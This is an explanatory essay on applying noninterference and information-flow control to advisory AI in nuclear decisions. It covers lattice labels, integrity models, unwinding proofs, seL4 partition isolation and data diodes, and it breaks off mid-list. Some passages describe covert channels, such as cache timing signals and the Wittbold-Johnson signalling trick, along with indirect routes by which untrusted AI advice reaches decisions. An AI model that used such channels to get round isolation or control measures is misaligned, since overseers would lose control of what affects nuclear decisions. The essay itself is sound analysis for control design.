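# Noninterference and information-flow control applied to human-mediated nuclear decisions

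## How a nuclear decision is reached and what information-flow control means

Information-flow control is the part of computer security that deals with where information may have an effect. File permissions determine who may open a document, while information-flow control also covers whether the document's content can then change a message, a display or another program's output, by any route, intended or not. Its central idea is noninterference, the condition that changing one class of inputs never changes a given class of outputs. Computer scientists developed these ideas from the 1970s onwards, largely to stop military secrets from leaking out of shared computers.

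Armed forces now use AI to sort intelligence, combine sensor data and draft assessments, and some of that work may reach people who take part in decisions about nuclear weapons. An advisory AI is an AI system that summarises, assesses or recommends but cannot issue or transmit an order. Several governments have promised that humans will make the decision, but this does not settle how much an advisory AI contributes to it. Information-flow control can be used to state that question exactly. It is less clear whether the theory can answer the question, because it was developed for programs, and here a person receives the advice and then decides.

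Nobody appears to have published a direct application of noninterference to a nuclear decision. As of late 2026, the formal literature covers programs, operating systems and networks, while the nuclear literature discusses the influence of AI without labels or proofs. Any claim that connects the two is therefore an inference from both literatures rather than a finding of either.

### From a sensor report to an order

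Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, procedures and equipment through which a state directs its nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems in US NC3. Most of them serve conventional missions as well as nuclear ones (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, 2025), which makes it hard to separate the nuclear part from the rest and control what information passes between them.

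The path to a decision begins with sensors. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), by two US senators who investigated a run of false alarms, is the most detailed public account of the early steps. It describes infrared satellites that detect the heat of a burning missile motor, and ground radars that track the missile some minutes later. The two rely on different physical effects, so each can check the other. At that time, the satellites and one type of radar sent their data directly to four command posts, including the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. NORAD also sent the other three posts its own analysis, so their duty officers had two versions of the data on submarine-launched missiles.

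An ambiguous signal started a series of up to three conferences, each with more senior participants. The first was the missile display conference, among duty officers. *Defensive Watch*, a Cold War account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the Pentagon's command centre opening this conference while the NORAD command director contacts sensor sites around the world. The director then tells everyone on the line whether the launch threatens North America. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have brought in the President. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979, and 78 more that dealt with possible threats to the continent. Four events in 1979 and 1980 led to threat assessment conferences, but no event had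 ever led to a missile attack conference.

Some of the commands have since changed, but the Nautilus Institute (2026), which studied a redacted US instruction on missile warning, found that NORAD and American space operators still lead the work. It also found that the doctrine for regional theatres allows some false warnings in exchange for more time to alert.

The steps that follow a serious warning are better documented. According to the Congressional Research Service, the President would join an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other military leaders, who would describe the possible attack and explain his options. He could pick a prepared plan from the satchel that a military aide carries near him or, if there is time, ask US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which commands the nuclear forces, to draw up another. He does not need anyone's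 agreement. To give the order, he identifies himself with codes that he reportedly carries on a card. The order goes to the Pentagon and to STRATCOM, and STRATCOM carries it out. A missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that the President would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide. A President considering first use, or choosing to delay a response, would have longer.

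The codes verify who gave the order, but not the quality of the information he received beforehand, and false information has entered the system before. On 3 June 1980 the display at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bomber force, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Hart and Goldwater reported that the cause was a faulty integrated circuit in a communications device at NORAD. The device constantly sent a test message with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the circuit was replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Officers recognised the data as false within minutes because the direct sensor feeds showed nothing, the supposed attack followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The first check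 was possible only because there was a direct feed as well as the processed one.

Advisory AI could be used at every step before the order. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks by an object's speed, shape and altitude. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, point to Pathfinder, a NORAD capability that combines data from more than 300 sensors into one picture. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to be used mainly in strategic warning and in decision support, where it would help commanders compare courses of action. The table matches these uses to the steps in the decision path; the entry for conferences is an inference.

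| Step | What happens | Where advisory AI could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites and radars report a possible launch | Sorting real tracks from false ones; spotting faulty sensors |
| Assessment | NORAD judges whether the event threatens North America | Combining many feeds into one picture |
| Conference | Duty officers, then senior commanders, compare evidence | Summaries of the situation; estimates of an adversary's intent |
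| Presidential decision | The President hears an assessment and a set of options | Comparing or drafting the options |
| Order | The President identifies himself; the Pentagon and STRATCOM receive the order | Nowhere, since an advisory AI cannot issue or transmit an order |

A combined picture would save an officer from having to read hundreds of feeds. But if it were the only picture he had, he could not make the comparison that exposed the 1980 error.

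### What is publicly known about AI in NC3

In its 2025 posture statement, quoted by Mishra and Reiner, STRATCOM said it would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and saw opportunities to move towards adopting them in the nuclear systems architecture. Saltini and colleagues report that General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, called AI central to modernising NC3 and wanted to use it to collect and process data, share information quickly with allies, and support decisions. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told the command's 2026 symposium that the Pentagon was modernising NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems, according to Salem in *STRATCOM*. He mentioned the two efforts side by side in a list of programmes, so the remark is weak evidence that AI and autonomous systems are being integrated into NC3.

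Sources disagree about how far AI has been integrated into nuclear operations. Scharre and Depp (2026) said in June that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Department of Defense. They said some work continues, for instance on the cybersecurity of NC3, but the department has focused on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions. Three days earlier, The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* had argued from government documents and contracts that the AI used in the war with Iran was coming to the nuclear arsenal. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) also treats the integration as already under way, and without adequate guardrails.

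These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Scharre and Depp were describing the department's priorities. The New Republic mostly discussed systems that predict a launch before it happens, which belong to intelligence at least as much as to NC3. Saltini and colleagues also infer that integration has begun, partly from agreements under which AI companies work with the American nuclear weapons laboratories. Those agreements cover research and model testing, so they are weak evidence about warning or decision systems. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would draw connections across satellite, radar and intelligence data, but the announcement doesn't show that the technology has been fielded.

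Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who once led the Pentagon's AI project Maven, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. This is hard to reconcile with STRATCOM's posture statement of the same year, unless "directly" is read very narrowly. His larger point, which holds either way, is that AI in neighbouring systems, such as surveillance sensors, conventional weapons and information networks, will influence nuclear decisions indirectly, and the people who make those decisions may not know it. For example, a language model that helped with a non-nuclear assessment could shape a broader assessment, which then feeds into nuclear planning with no mention of the model. Shanahan therefore wants staffs to disclose any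 generative AI used in such work.

Public sources show that early-warning systems use automation, mostly for narrow tasks. Mishra and Reiner describe rule-based systems that identify a launch and its trajectory and pass the result to human operators for validation. There is no public evidence that a warning conference has received a language model's assessment. Shanahan's indirect route does not depend on that happening, because it runs through offices that are not considered nuclear.

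### Access control and information flow

Access control, the older and more familiar kind of protection, cannot block that route. Suppose a command bars all AI-generated text from its operations room. An analyst in another building reads an AI summary, finds it alarming, and moves a related report to the top of the morning briefing. People wrote the whole report, and nobody in the operations room has opened a forbidden file, but the AI has still affected what they read first.

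Programs behave in the same way. Suppose a program can read a secret bit and write to a public file, and it writes "yes" to the file if the bit is 1 and "no" otherwise. The program never copies the bit, but anyone who reads the file learns it. Computer scientists call this an implicit flow, in which information travels through the choice of what to do rather than through copied data. An information-flow rule has to catch implicit flows, which a check on who opened which file would miss.

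Flow rules can protect confidentiality, meaning that secret inputs should not affect public outputs, or integrity, meaning that untrusted inputs should not affect trusted outputs. Confidentiality concerns where information goes and integrity concerns where it comes from, but the mathematics is nearly the same with the direction reversed, and one framework covers both.

### Labels in a lattice

Dorothy Denning supplied that framework in 1976, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Each piece of data gets a label. The labels have an order, written ≤, where L₁ ≤ L₂ means that information with label L₁ may flow to a place with label L₂. Any two labels also have a least upper bound, written L₁ ⊔ L₂, which is the lowest label that both may flow to. (They have a greatest lower bound too, and an order with both properties is a lattice.) If a program computes y from the inputs x₁ to xₙ,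 the flow is permitted only when

L(x₁) ⊔ L(x₂) ⊔ … ⊔ L(xₙ) ≤ L(y).

In words, the result must carry a label at least as restrictive as that of every input that went into it.

The simplest confidentiality lattice has two labels, with public ≤ secret. Public data may flow into a secret file, but secret data may not flow into a public one. An integrity label marks how much someone trusts a piece of data or a process, and the simplest integrity lattice is trusted ≤ untrusted. Trusted is the lower label because trusted data may flow anywhere, while untrusted data may flow only to places labeled untrusted. Combining trusted and untrusted data therefore produces untrusted data (trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted).

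A system can label data for both secrecy and trust. An AI summary of classified satellite images is secret and untrusted. A published weather report from a reliable service is public and trusted, so it may flow anywhere. Some pairs of labels are unordered, which means data may not flow between them in either direction. For example, secret, trusted radar data may not flow into a public, untrusted web page because that would leak it, and adding anything from the page to the radar record is also forbidden because it would corrupt the record. A document that draws on both is secret and untrusted, which is the top of the lattice formed by the four possible labels.

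Two sets of rules from the same decade turn this order into limits on reading and writing. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote theirs to protect secrets. A user or program may not read data above its own level ("no read up") or write to data below it ("no write down"). The second rule guards against the software that a cleared user runs. The user can presumably keep a secret, but the software might hold a hidden instruction to copy what it reads into an unclassified file.

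Kenneth Biba reversed both rules to protect integrity. A trusted process may not read untrusted data ("no read down"), and an untrusted process may not write to trusted data ("no write up"). He also added a rule on invocation, which bars a process from calling a more trusted one. If an AI could not write to the launch-warning record but could trigger the trusted program that summons a conference, it would satisfy the rule on writing but break the rule on invocation.

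Biba's integrity rules are impractical for an officer who receives AI advice. Under the strict version, a trusted officer may not read untrusted advice. Under a gentler version that Biba also described, a subject may read anything, but its integrity drops to the lowest level it has read. The officer could then read the advice, but afterwards he could no longer make a trusted decision.

### Why the problem is one of endorsement

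Working systems get around this problem by allowing deliberate exceptions. Declassification is an exception that lets secret information be released. For example, anyone who sees "wrong password" on a login screen learns that the password is not the one just typed. Endorsement, the integrity counterpart, lets untrusted information be treated as trusted. A bank's website does this when it checks the amount a customer typed and then acts on it.

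The problem with nuclear advice from an AI system is one of endorsement. An untrusted assessment may change a decision that the state treats as trusted. An officer who reads the assessment and then acts with his full authority has in effect endorsed it, whether or not he meant to. People in the field often use "the declassification problem" loosely for the general difficulty of allowing exceptions without making the rule meaningless, but that name is misleading here because it suggests leaks. An AI system with access to classified data could certainly leak it, but that is a separate worry with separate remedies. In GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, Correll similarly calls for protecting the integrity of the information that underpins operational decisions, though he was speaking of the information environment at large.

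Two of the false alarms that Hart and Goldwater list show what an integrity label can and cannot do. On 9 November 1979 someone inadvertently fed simulated data into NORAD's computer system, which then reported a mass raid. The data flowed from an untrusted source into a trusted display, and a rule that kept test data out of live displays would have prevented this. The false alarm of June 1980 came from a faulty circuit inside NORAD's own equipment, which any sensible scheme would have labelled trusted. No untrusted input contributed to the error, so the same rule would not have prevented it. A label records where information came from, not whether it is true, so an AI assessment labelled "untrusted" may well be right.

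### The watch officer

In a fictional example, a watch officer sees a sensor report S, which is either *quiet* or *launch*, and an AI assessment A, which rates the threat as *low* or *high*. He then decides whether to convene a conference. The table gives the probability that he does so for each combination of S and A. All four numbers are made up and describe no real officer or system.

| | A = low | A = high |
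|---|---|---|
| **S = quiet** | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| **S = launch** | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The sensor report is trusted, the assessment is untrusted, and the decision to convene is supposed to be trusted. The probabilities describe how the officer tends to act over many similar nights. He does not consult them and may not know them.

The sensors affect this officer's decision most. For either assessment, a change from *quiet* to *launch* raises the probability that he convenes a conference by about 0.7. The assessment also matters. When the sensors are quiet, changing the rating from *low* to *high* raises that probability from 0.01 to 0.20. When the sensors show a launch, changing it from *high* to *low* raises the probability that he fails to convene from 0.05 to 0.30. An adversary who could tamper with the assessment might want to cause either a false alarm or a missed one.

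The table doesn't show how often each combination of S and A occurs or how often the assessment is correct. It therefore shows how the officer responds to advice, but not whether he would be better off without the advice.

His nearest real counterpart is the duty officer at the National Military Command Center, who convened the conferences on 3 June 1980. Convening a conference is much less serious than launching a missile, but it still has effects. When he called the threat assessment conference, staff at every command post were already convinced that the data were false, and he called it mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The procedure for such a conference included preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off, and the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

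## Noninterference and why useful advice violates it

In the watch-officer example, an untrusted assessment changes the probability of a decision that ought to be trusted. Noninterference is the condition that rules this out. Goguen and Meseguer first defined it formally in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). They were mainly concerned with computers, but they wrote that their approach also applied to systems with manual components and even to "entirely manual systems". Applying it to a process that includes a person therefore fits their intent, although they gave no such example.

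### Deleting one user's commands

The model is a machine with users, commands, states and outputs. It starts in a fixed state. When a user issues a command, one function determines the next state and another determines what each user sees in that state. A history w is the list of commands issued so far, in order, each paired with the user who issued it.

Take two groups of users, G and G′. Let purge(w, G) be what remains of the history after deleting every command that came from a member of G. Let out(w, u) be what user u sees once the machine has run through w. Then G does not interfere with G′ if

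out(w, u) = out(purge(w, G), u), for every history w and every user u in G′.

Noninterference requires that the members of G′ always see exactly what they would have seen if the members of G had never used the machine. The condition covers every possible history, so it fails if deleting G's commands from even one history changes what G′ sees, however unlikely that history is.

The definition doesn't mention secrecy, so the same equation protects integrity if G is untrusted and G′ relies on trusted outputs. Two of Goguen and Meseguer's examples work as integrity rules. In one, commands that create, modify or delete a file have no effect on what a particular user reads from it. In the other, commands to change the table of permissions have no effect unless a designated security officer issues them. A rule that only the President can order a launch has the same form.

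They also listed what they left out: verifying users' identities, the conclusions people draw from information they are allowed to have, and equipment faults. The faulty circuit of June 1980 is an example of the last. Their model also leaves out whatever users learn outside the system. If an officer hears about the AI's assessment in a corridor, a proof about his display does not cover it.

### A light that passes and a light that fails

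The smallest useful example is a warning light with two states, on and off, that is initially off. The trusted sensors can send *launch* or *quiet*, and the untrusted AI can send *high* or *low*. The officer sees only the light. The table shows two ways to wire it.

| Command | Isolated light | Shared light |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors send *launch* | Turns on | Turns on |
| Sensors send *quiet* | Turns off | Turns off |
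| AI sends *high* | No change | Turns on |
| AI sends *low* | No change | No change |

The shared light violates noninterference. If the sensors send *quiet* and the AI then sends *high*, the light is on. Without the AI's command it would be off, so the officer sees a difference. A tester could easily miss this by checking only the history in which the sensors send *launch* and the AI then sends *high*, because the light is then on with or without the AI's command.

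The isolated light passes, but trying histories one by one cannot prove it, because there is no limit to their length. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, sets out a shortcut that goes back to Goguen and Meseguer, the unwinding theorem. It replaces the condition on whole histories with three conditions on single steps. The first step is to say which states look alike to the officer. Then:

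- in states that look alike, he must get the same output;
- the same command, given in two states that look alike, must lead to two states that again look alike;
- a command from the AI must lead to a state that looks the same to him as the one before it.

If all three conditions hold, noninterference follows by induction on the length of the history. Each command from the AI leaves the officer's view unchanged, and after every other command, the states reached by the full and purged histories still look alike to the officer. For the isolated light, two states look alike only if they are the same state, so the first two conditions hold automatically. The third holds because neither *high* nor *low* changes the state. The shared light violates the third condition because *high* switches it from off to on.

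### The two-run version

Many programs take all their inputs at the start and give their results at the end. For these, researchers compare two complete runs instead of deleting commands. In the version that Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give, s₁ ≈ s₂ means that two states of the computer's memory agree on everything public. A program P satisfies noninterference if, whenever

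s₁ ≈ s₂, P takes s₁ to s₁′, and P takes s₂ to s₂′,

it follows that s₁′ ≈ s₂′. For integrity, ≈ means agreement on everything trusted. Run the program twice with the same trusted inputs and any untrusted inputs at all, and the trusted results must match. A program that summons a conference when the sensors report a launch passes. A program that summons one when the sensors report a launch or the AI's rating is high fails, because with quiet sensors the two ratings give different results.

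The formula applies only to runs that finish. Suppose a program summons a conference if the rating is high and otherwise loops forever. All finished runs produce the same output, so the program satisfies the formula, even though the rating determines whether anyone is summoned. Clarkson and Schneider also give a stricter version, which requires that either both runs finish or neither does. A warning program needs the stricter version because, to the people waiting for a warning, a program that hangs looks the same as a night when nothing happened.

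The two forms also differ in what they compare: the deletion form compares advice with no advice, while the two-run form compares one piece of advice with another. An officer who becomes more careful whenever the AI sends a message, whatever its content, would violate the deletion form but satisfy the two-run form. From here on, "no message" counts as one of the possible untrusted inputs, which removes this difference.

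### Why the record of one crisis cannot show whether it held

Most security rules concern single runs of a system. For example, a rule may forbid a system from writing to the network after it has read a file, and the log of one run can show that the system broke the rule. Clarkson and Schneider, who give this example, call such a rule a trace property, where a trace is the sequence of states in one run. A ban on opening AI-generated text in an operations room is also a trace property, and an investigator with a complete log could find a breach.

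Violating noninterference takes two runs with the same trusted inputs and different trusted results, so no single run can violate it. Clarkson and Schneider use the term "hyperproperty" for a condition on the whole set of a system's possible runs, and every information-flow policy they investigated was a hyperproperty.

The second run is easy to get when the system is a program. Researchers can join the program to a copy of itself with all the variables renamed, start both halves with the same trusted inputs, and check whether the trusted results agree. They can then check single runs of the longer program instead of pairs of runs of the original. If they can't see the code, they can reset the system and run it again. Clarkson and Schneider include this ability to rerun a system in their account of what an observer can find out.

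Nobody can tell from one night's log whether an officer violated noninterference, because that depends on what he would have done with a different rating, and nobody can copy an officer or reset a crisis to find out. Suppose the log shows quiet sensors, a high rating from the AI, and an officer who convened a conference. The officer in the made-up table does this with probability 0.20, but with a low rating he would have convened with probability 0.01. A colleague who ignores the AI and convenes on one quiet night in five would leave the same log with the same probability. Only the first officer violates noninterference, and more detail about that night would not distinguish him from his colleague. Even if he said the AI swayed him, that would only be testimony about what he would have done with a different rating.

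### Systems that do not always do the same thing

A person given the same information twice sometimes makes different decisions. Under the definitions so far, this variation alone would count as a violation, even if the officer never looked at the AI's assessment. Computer scientists encountered the same problem in programs that depend on random numbers or on the order in which a computer schedules its tasks.

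David Sutherland's answer, from the 1980s, was nondeducibility, which requires that someone who sees only the public outputs cannot rule out any possible secret input. *Secure Typed Languages* (Meyers, 2019) states the condition in terms of two starting states. For every result that can follow from either state, a result that looks the same to the observer must be able to follow from the other. The integrity counterpart would require that, with the sensor report fixed, any decision possible after one assessment is also possible after every other.

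Nondeducibility has a well-known weakness, which Todd Wittbold and Dale Johnson showed in 1990 with a short program. O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong retell the example in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*. The program picks an unpredictable bit x and shows it to a user who holds secrets. That user types a bit y, and the program publishes 0 if x and y are equal and 1 if they differ. An outsider who sees the published bit cannot tell what y was, because x could have been either value, so the program satisfies nondeducibility. But the user sees x before he types, so he can send a 1 by typing the opposite of x, or a 0 by typing x itself. The outsider receives the intended bit every time, even though he cannot tell what the user typed.

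Wittbold and Johnson concluded that a definition must protect the user's strategy, meaning his rule for choosing each input based on what he has seen so far. Clark and Hunt show in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs* that considering strategies adds nothing when a program is deterministic, so the weakness depends on the unpredictable bit. An officer is not deterministic, and he may ask an AI several questions in a row, which lets the AI adapt each answer to the questions he has asked. Testing his response to fixed messages, one at a time, could therefore understate how much the AI can influence him. This conclusion is an inference, since O'Neill and colleagues count humans among the users who interact with a program but do not treat a human as the system under test.

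The second weakness of nondeducibility, and the more damaging one here, is that it considers only what is possible, not how likely it is. O'Neill and colleagues describe a program that outputs 0 with probability 0.99 if a secret number is even and 0.01 if it is odd. Both outputs are always possible, so the program satisfies nondeducibility, even though its output strongly indicates whether the number is even. The watch officer satisfies it for the same reason. All four probabilities in his table lie strictly between 0 and 1, so he might or might not convene, whatever the AI reports. An officer who almost always obeyed the AI would also satisfy it, provided that he occasionally disobeyed.

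A system that passes a test of possibility can also fail it after becoming more predictable. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. It passes because its possible outputs don't depend on the secret. If it is restricted to the third option, which was always open to it, it outputs the secret on every run. The parallel for a command would be an office where officers use their own judgment and either decision is possible on any night. If new training teaches them to follow the AI's rating, they make only decisions they could have made before, but the office now fails the test.

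McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, objected on different grounds that nondeducibility is a theory of information sharing rather than information flow. Suppose, for example, that the AI only repeats the sensor report, and the officer follows the sensors and never reads the AI's rating. Anyone who learns his decision can work out the rating, because both came from the same sensors. The rating and the decision share information although neither affected the other. To find out whether the rating affects the decision, a tester has to hold the sensors fixed and change the rating.

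### Probabilistic noninterference and the watch officer

The remaining version compares probabilities. Gray (1992) developed a general model of probabilistic computer systems and two definitions of information-flow security for it, and he and Paul Syverson later built a formal logic on such ideas in *A Logical Approach to Multilevel Security of Probabilistic Systems*. O'Neill and colleagues adapted their condition to programs that exchange messages with users. Every sequence of public outputs must have the same probability whatever strategy the secret-holding user follows. For a single decision D, a trusted sensor report S and an untrusted assessment A, the integrity form is

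Pr(D = d | S = s, A = a) = Pr(D = d | S = s, A = a′),

for every decision d, every sensor report s and every pair of assessments a and a′. The sensors may affect the decision as much as they like. With the sensor report fixed, the assessment must not change the probability of any decision at all. In line with McLean's point, each side has to mean the probability if someone set the assessment to that value. Ordinary records could mislead, because the AI may give high ratings on nights when the officer has also heard other bad news.

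Probabilistic noninterference is the only version here that could sensibly apply to a person, because it allows an officer to be inconsistent as long as his inconsistency does not depend on the AI. The deterministic definitions treat ordinary human variation as interference. Almost everyone satisfies nondeducibility, since a person could conceivably do almost anything.

Applying the equation still assumes that the decision-maker has stable probabilities to compare. That is a fair approximation for a duty officer who handles many similar events and takes part in exercises. It is much less clear for a President facing a warning of nuclear attack, because there is no series of comparable decisions from which to estimate the probabilities. The equation still describes how the President is disposed to act, but no one could check it.

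Applied to the watch officer, the test takes two comparisons, each within a row:

| Sensor report | Probability of convening if A = low | Probability of convening if A = high | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.01 | 0.20 | No |
| Launch | 0.70 | 0.95 | No |

He violates noninterference in both rows, and either row alone would have been enough. The difference between 0.01 and 0.70 in the first column is not a violation, because the trusted sensor report changes between those two entries. The size of the differences within a row, and how many bits they amount to, are separate questions.

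Noninterference limits what may affect a decision but does not ensure that the decision is good. An officer who convened with probability 0.05 on quiet nights and 0.85 after a reported launch, whatever the AI's rating, would satisfy it, even though he would fail to convene after 15% of reported launches.

Exercises could reveal fairly quickly that the officer in the table fails. In 100 simulated quiet nights with each rating, he would convene about once when the rating was low and about 20 times when it was high. Establishing a pass is much harder. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a tester would need roughly 160,000 simulated nights with each rating to have a good chance of telling 0.010 from 0.011. Even then, trials can't show that a difference is zero, only limit how large it might be. The proof for the isolated light, by contrast, took three short checks.

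### The argument that useful advice must interfere

The officer's numbers are invented, but any officer who benefits from an AI's advice when he decides will fail the same test, whatever the numbers are.

The first is that advice is useful to a decision only if, in some situation, different advice or no advice would change the decision or its probability. That situation can be rare. For example, advice about an unusual sensor fault is useful if it would change what the officer does when the fault occurs.

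The second premise is the definition of noninterference. If the advice is untrusted and the decision is trusted, changing the advice must never change the decision.

So a decision process that satisfies noninterference gains nothing from the advice. This is an inference from the definition of noninterference and an ordinary view of what advice is for. Neither the formal nor the nuclear literature appears to state it for nuclear decisions.

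A short calculation makes the same point. Let v(d, t) be how good the decision d is when the true situation is t. The officer knows about the situation only through the sensor report s and the assessment a, so the average value of his decisions is the sum, over all values of s, a, t and d, of

Pr(s, a, t) × Pr(d | s, a) × v(d, t).

Under noninterference, Pr(d | s, a) is the same for every a, and can be written Pr(d | s). Adding up over a then leaves the sum of

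Pr(s, t) × Pr(d | s) × v(d, t).

The officer's average performance does not depend on the AI's assessment, so it would be the same with a perfect AI, one that gave ratings at random, or no AI.

Suppose, using numbers invented for an exercise, that the sensors are quiet in 100 scenarios but have missed a real launch in 10 of them. The AI gives a high rating in 8 of those 10 and in 9 of the 90 harmless ones. An officer who convenes a conference whenever the rating is high catches 8 launches and calls 9 needless conferences. A second officer who also calls 17 conferences, but chooses when without regard to the rating, catches 1.7 launches on average and calls about 15 needless conferences. The first officer's whole advantage comes from acting differently on different ratings, which the noninterference condition forbids.

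Violating noninterference does not show that advice is useful, since advice can also change a decision for the worse. The argument also applies to human sources. If a state labelled a human intelligence service's reports untrusted, those reports could not help a trusted decision without interfering with it. A state could avoid the violation by labelling the AI trusted, but noninterference would then place no limit on the AI.

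Rushby describes the same conflict in computer engineering, using the example of a device that encrypts messages before they go out onto a network. One side handles readable text, and the other must send out something that depends on that text, or no message would arrive. The readable side must therefore interfere with the network side, so Rushby proposed a weaker condition that allows this interference only through named components. In an advisory arrangement, the named component would be a person.

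### Can advice help without changing the decision?

The calculation assumes that advice has value only through its effect on the decision. Defenders of advisory AI have several familiar arguments that advice is also valuable in other ways, and some of these arguments are partly right.

Advice that only confirms what the officer already thinks can still violate noninterference. Confirmation is informative only if the AI could have disagreed, and useful only if disagreement would have mattered. When the sensors report a launch and the AI agrees, the officer in the table convenes with probability 0.95. If the AI had disagreed, the probability would have been 0.70. The advice therefore affects his decision, even though it appears to do nothing when he and the AI agree. If he would have been just as likely to convene after a disagreement, noninterference would hold, but the confirmation would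 add nothing to his decision.

Advice may also make an officer more confident in a choice without changing it. Whether this counts as interference depends on which outputs the analyst treats as trusted. If the only trusted output is whether a conference takes place, a change in confidence alone is not interference. But in a warning conference, a firm answer from the NORAD director would probably carry more weight than a hesitant one. If the director's statement is a trusted output, a change in its tone caused by the AI is a violation. If it is not, the AI's influence reaches the next conference through a statement that the analysis leaves out.

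Speed is the hardest case for the argument. An officer might reach the same decision in two minutes with the AI and in six without it, which is clearly useful when a President may have less than ten minutes. Some definitions of noninterference would allow this. Users in O'Neill and colleagues' model cannot see when an event happens, so a message that arrives sooner counts as the same message. O'Neill and colleagues note that adding a clock would make the model sensitive to time. A model of nuclear warning should include the clock, because a conference that starts four minutes earlier leaves more time to check the sensors and consider other options. If the time of the decision is a trusted output, a faster decision is a different output, so the advice has interfered.

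An AI might save the officer time by summarizing the sensor feeds. If he reads the summary in place of the feeds, a different summary could have led him to a different decision, which violates noninterference. If he reads all the feeds anyway, he saves little time. An AI that only points him to the feed worth reading also violates noninterference. He sees trusted data there, but he looked because of the AI, and with another pointer he might have looked elsewhere or too late. That leaves tasks that have no bearing on the decision, such as formatting the log afterwards, which an AI can do while satisfying noninterference.

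The last defence is that advice may improve an officer's reasons without changing his choice. An officer who might have been right by luck is now right because the AI helped him understand the evidence. Many people would call this better even if nothing else changed, and on that view the first premise holds only for usefulness to the decision, not for usefulness in general. In practice, though, reasons usually have effects. The officer may give them to his superiors during the crisis, and his commanders may revise their training or procedures after reading them. He may also apply what he learned next time. Goguen and Meseguer's definition covers the whole history, so if Monday's advice changes what he decides on Friday, deleting it would change a trusted output, and the process violates noninterference.

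## Isolated machines connected by a human decision-maker

A state that wants useful advice has to give up noninterference between the advice and the decision, but it can still have noninterference between machines. Engineers have two well-developed ways to keep the computer that runs the AI from affecting the computer that sends the order. They can prove that the software keeps programs apart, or link the machines with hardware that carries data in only one direction.

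### The proof for the seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel is the program that controls the hardware and decides which other programs may share memory or exchange messages. seL4 is a small kernel built so that mathematicians could verify it. In *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (2013), Toby Murray and colleagues divided a computer into partitions, each with its own programs and memory, and specified which partitions could affect which others. They then proved that the kernel allows no other effects between partitions. Software checked every step of the proof, which covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code and not just a simplified model of them.

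Murray and colleagues first proved that each step in an abstract description of the kernel meets conditions like the unwinding conditions for the warning light. They then extended the proof to the C code, relying on earlier work showing that the code does only what the description permits. Such an extension can fail if security is defined by which outcomes are possible, because a system that meets that definition may violate it once it becomes more predictable. They avoided this by using a definition that rules out any unpredictable behaviour a partition could observe, and they rewrote parts of the description to meet it.

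The proof also required changes to the seL4 kernel and restrictions on how it can be configured. Partitions now run in fixed turns, so a busy partition cannot take time from a quiet one. Only the timer may interrupt a running program, so programs have to check their devices regularly. These restrictions make the computer less convenient to use, and the proof does not apply to a seL4 system that ignores them.

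Murray and colleagues assumed that the hardware, the compiler, the start-up code and the kernel's small amount of assembly code were correct. They also left out timing channels, in which one program affects how long another program's work takes. For example, two programs may share a cache, a small store of recently used data. If the first program fills the cache, the second has to fetch its data from slower memory and can measure the delay. The first program can therefore send a 1 by filling the cache or a 0 by leaving it alone, without writing anything that the second is allowed to read.

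Later work has removed some of these gaps. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein, 2013) checked the compiled program for one type of processor against the C code, so the compiler no longer had to be trusted there. *Time Protection* (Qian Ge and colleagues, 2019) modified seL4 to give each partition its own share of the large caches, clear the small ones at every switch between partitions, and make every switch take the same time. This closed many timing channels, but some processors have internal state that software cannot clear. *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems* (Robert Sison and colleagues, 2023) gave a machine-checked proof that such measures work in a general model of an operating system, but the proof does not cover seL4's own code.

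seL4 has also held up against attackers. Klein and colleagues describe a trial on an unmanned Boeing helicopter in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018). Professional attackers received full control of the partition that ran the camera, and they could not get out of it to reach the flight controls. There is no public evidence that any state uses seL4 for nuclear command, but the same design could keep an advisory AI out of the partition that handles orders.

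### One-way links

A data diode is a link that carries data in one direction only. It usually consists of a light source on one network, a light detector on another, and a single optical fibre between them. Ordinary network software expects replies, so a server on each side has to hide the fact that none will come. A file crosses in four steps:

1. The sending server accepts the file from its own network and confirms receipt, as any server would.
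2. It cuts the file into numbered packets and adds spare data, from which the other side can rebuild packets that go missing.
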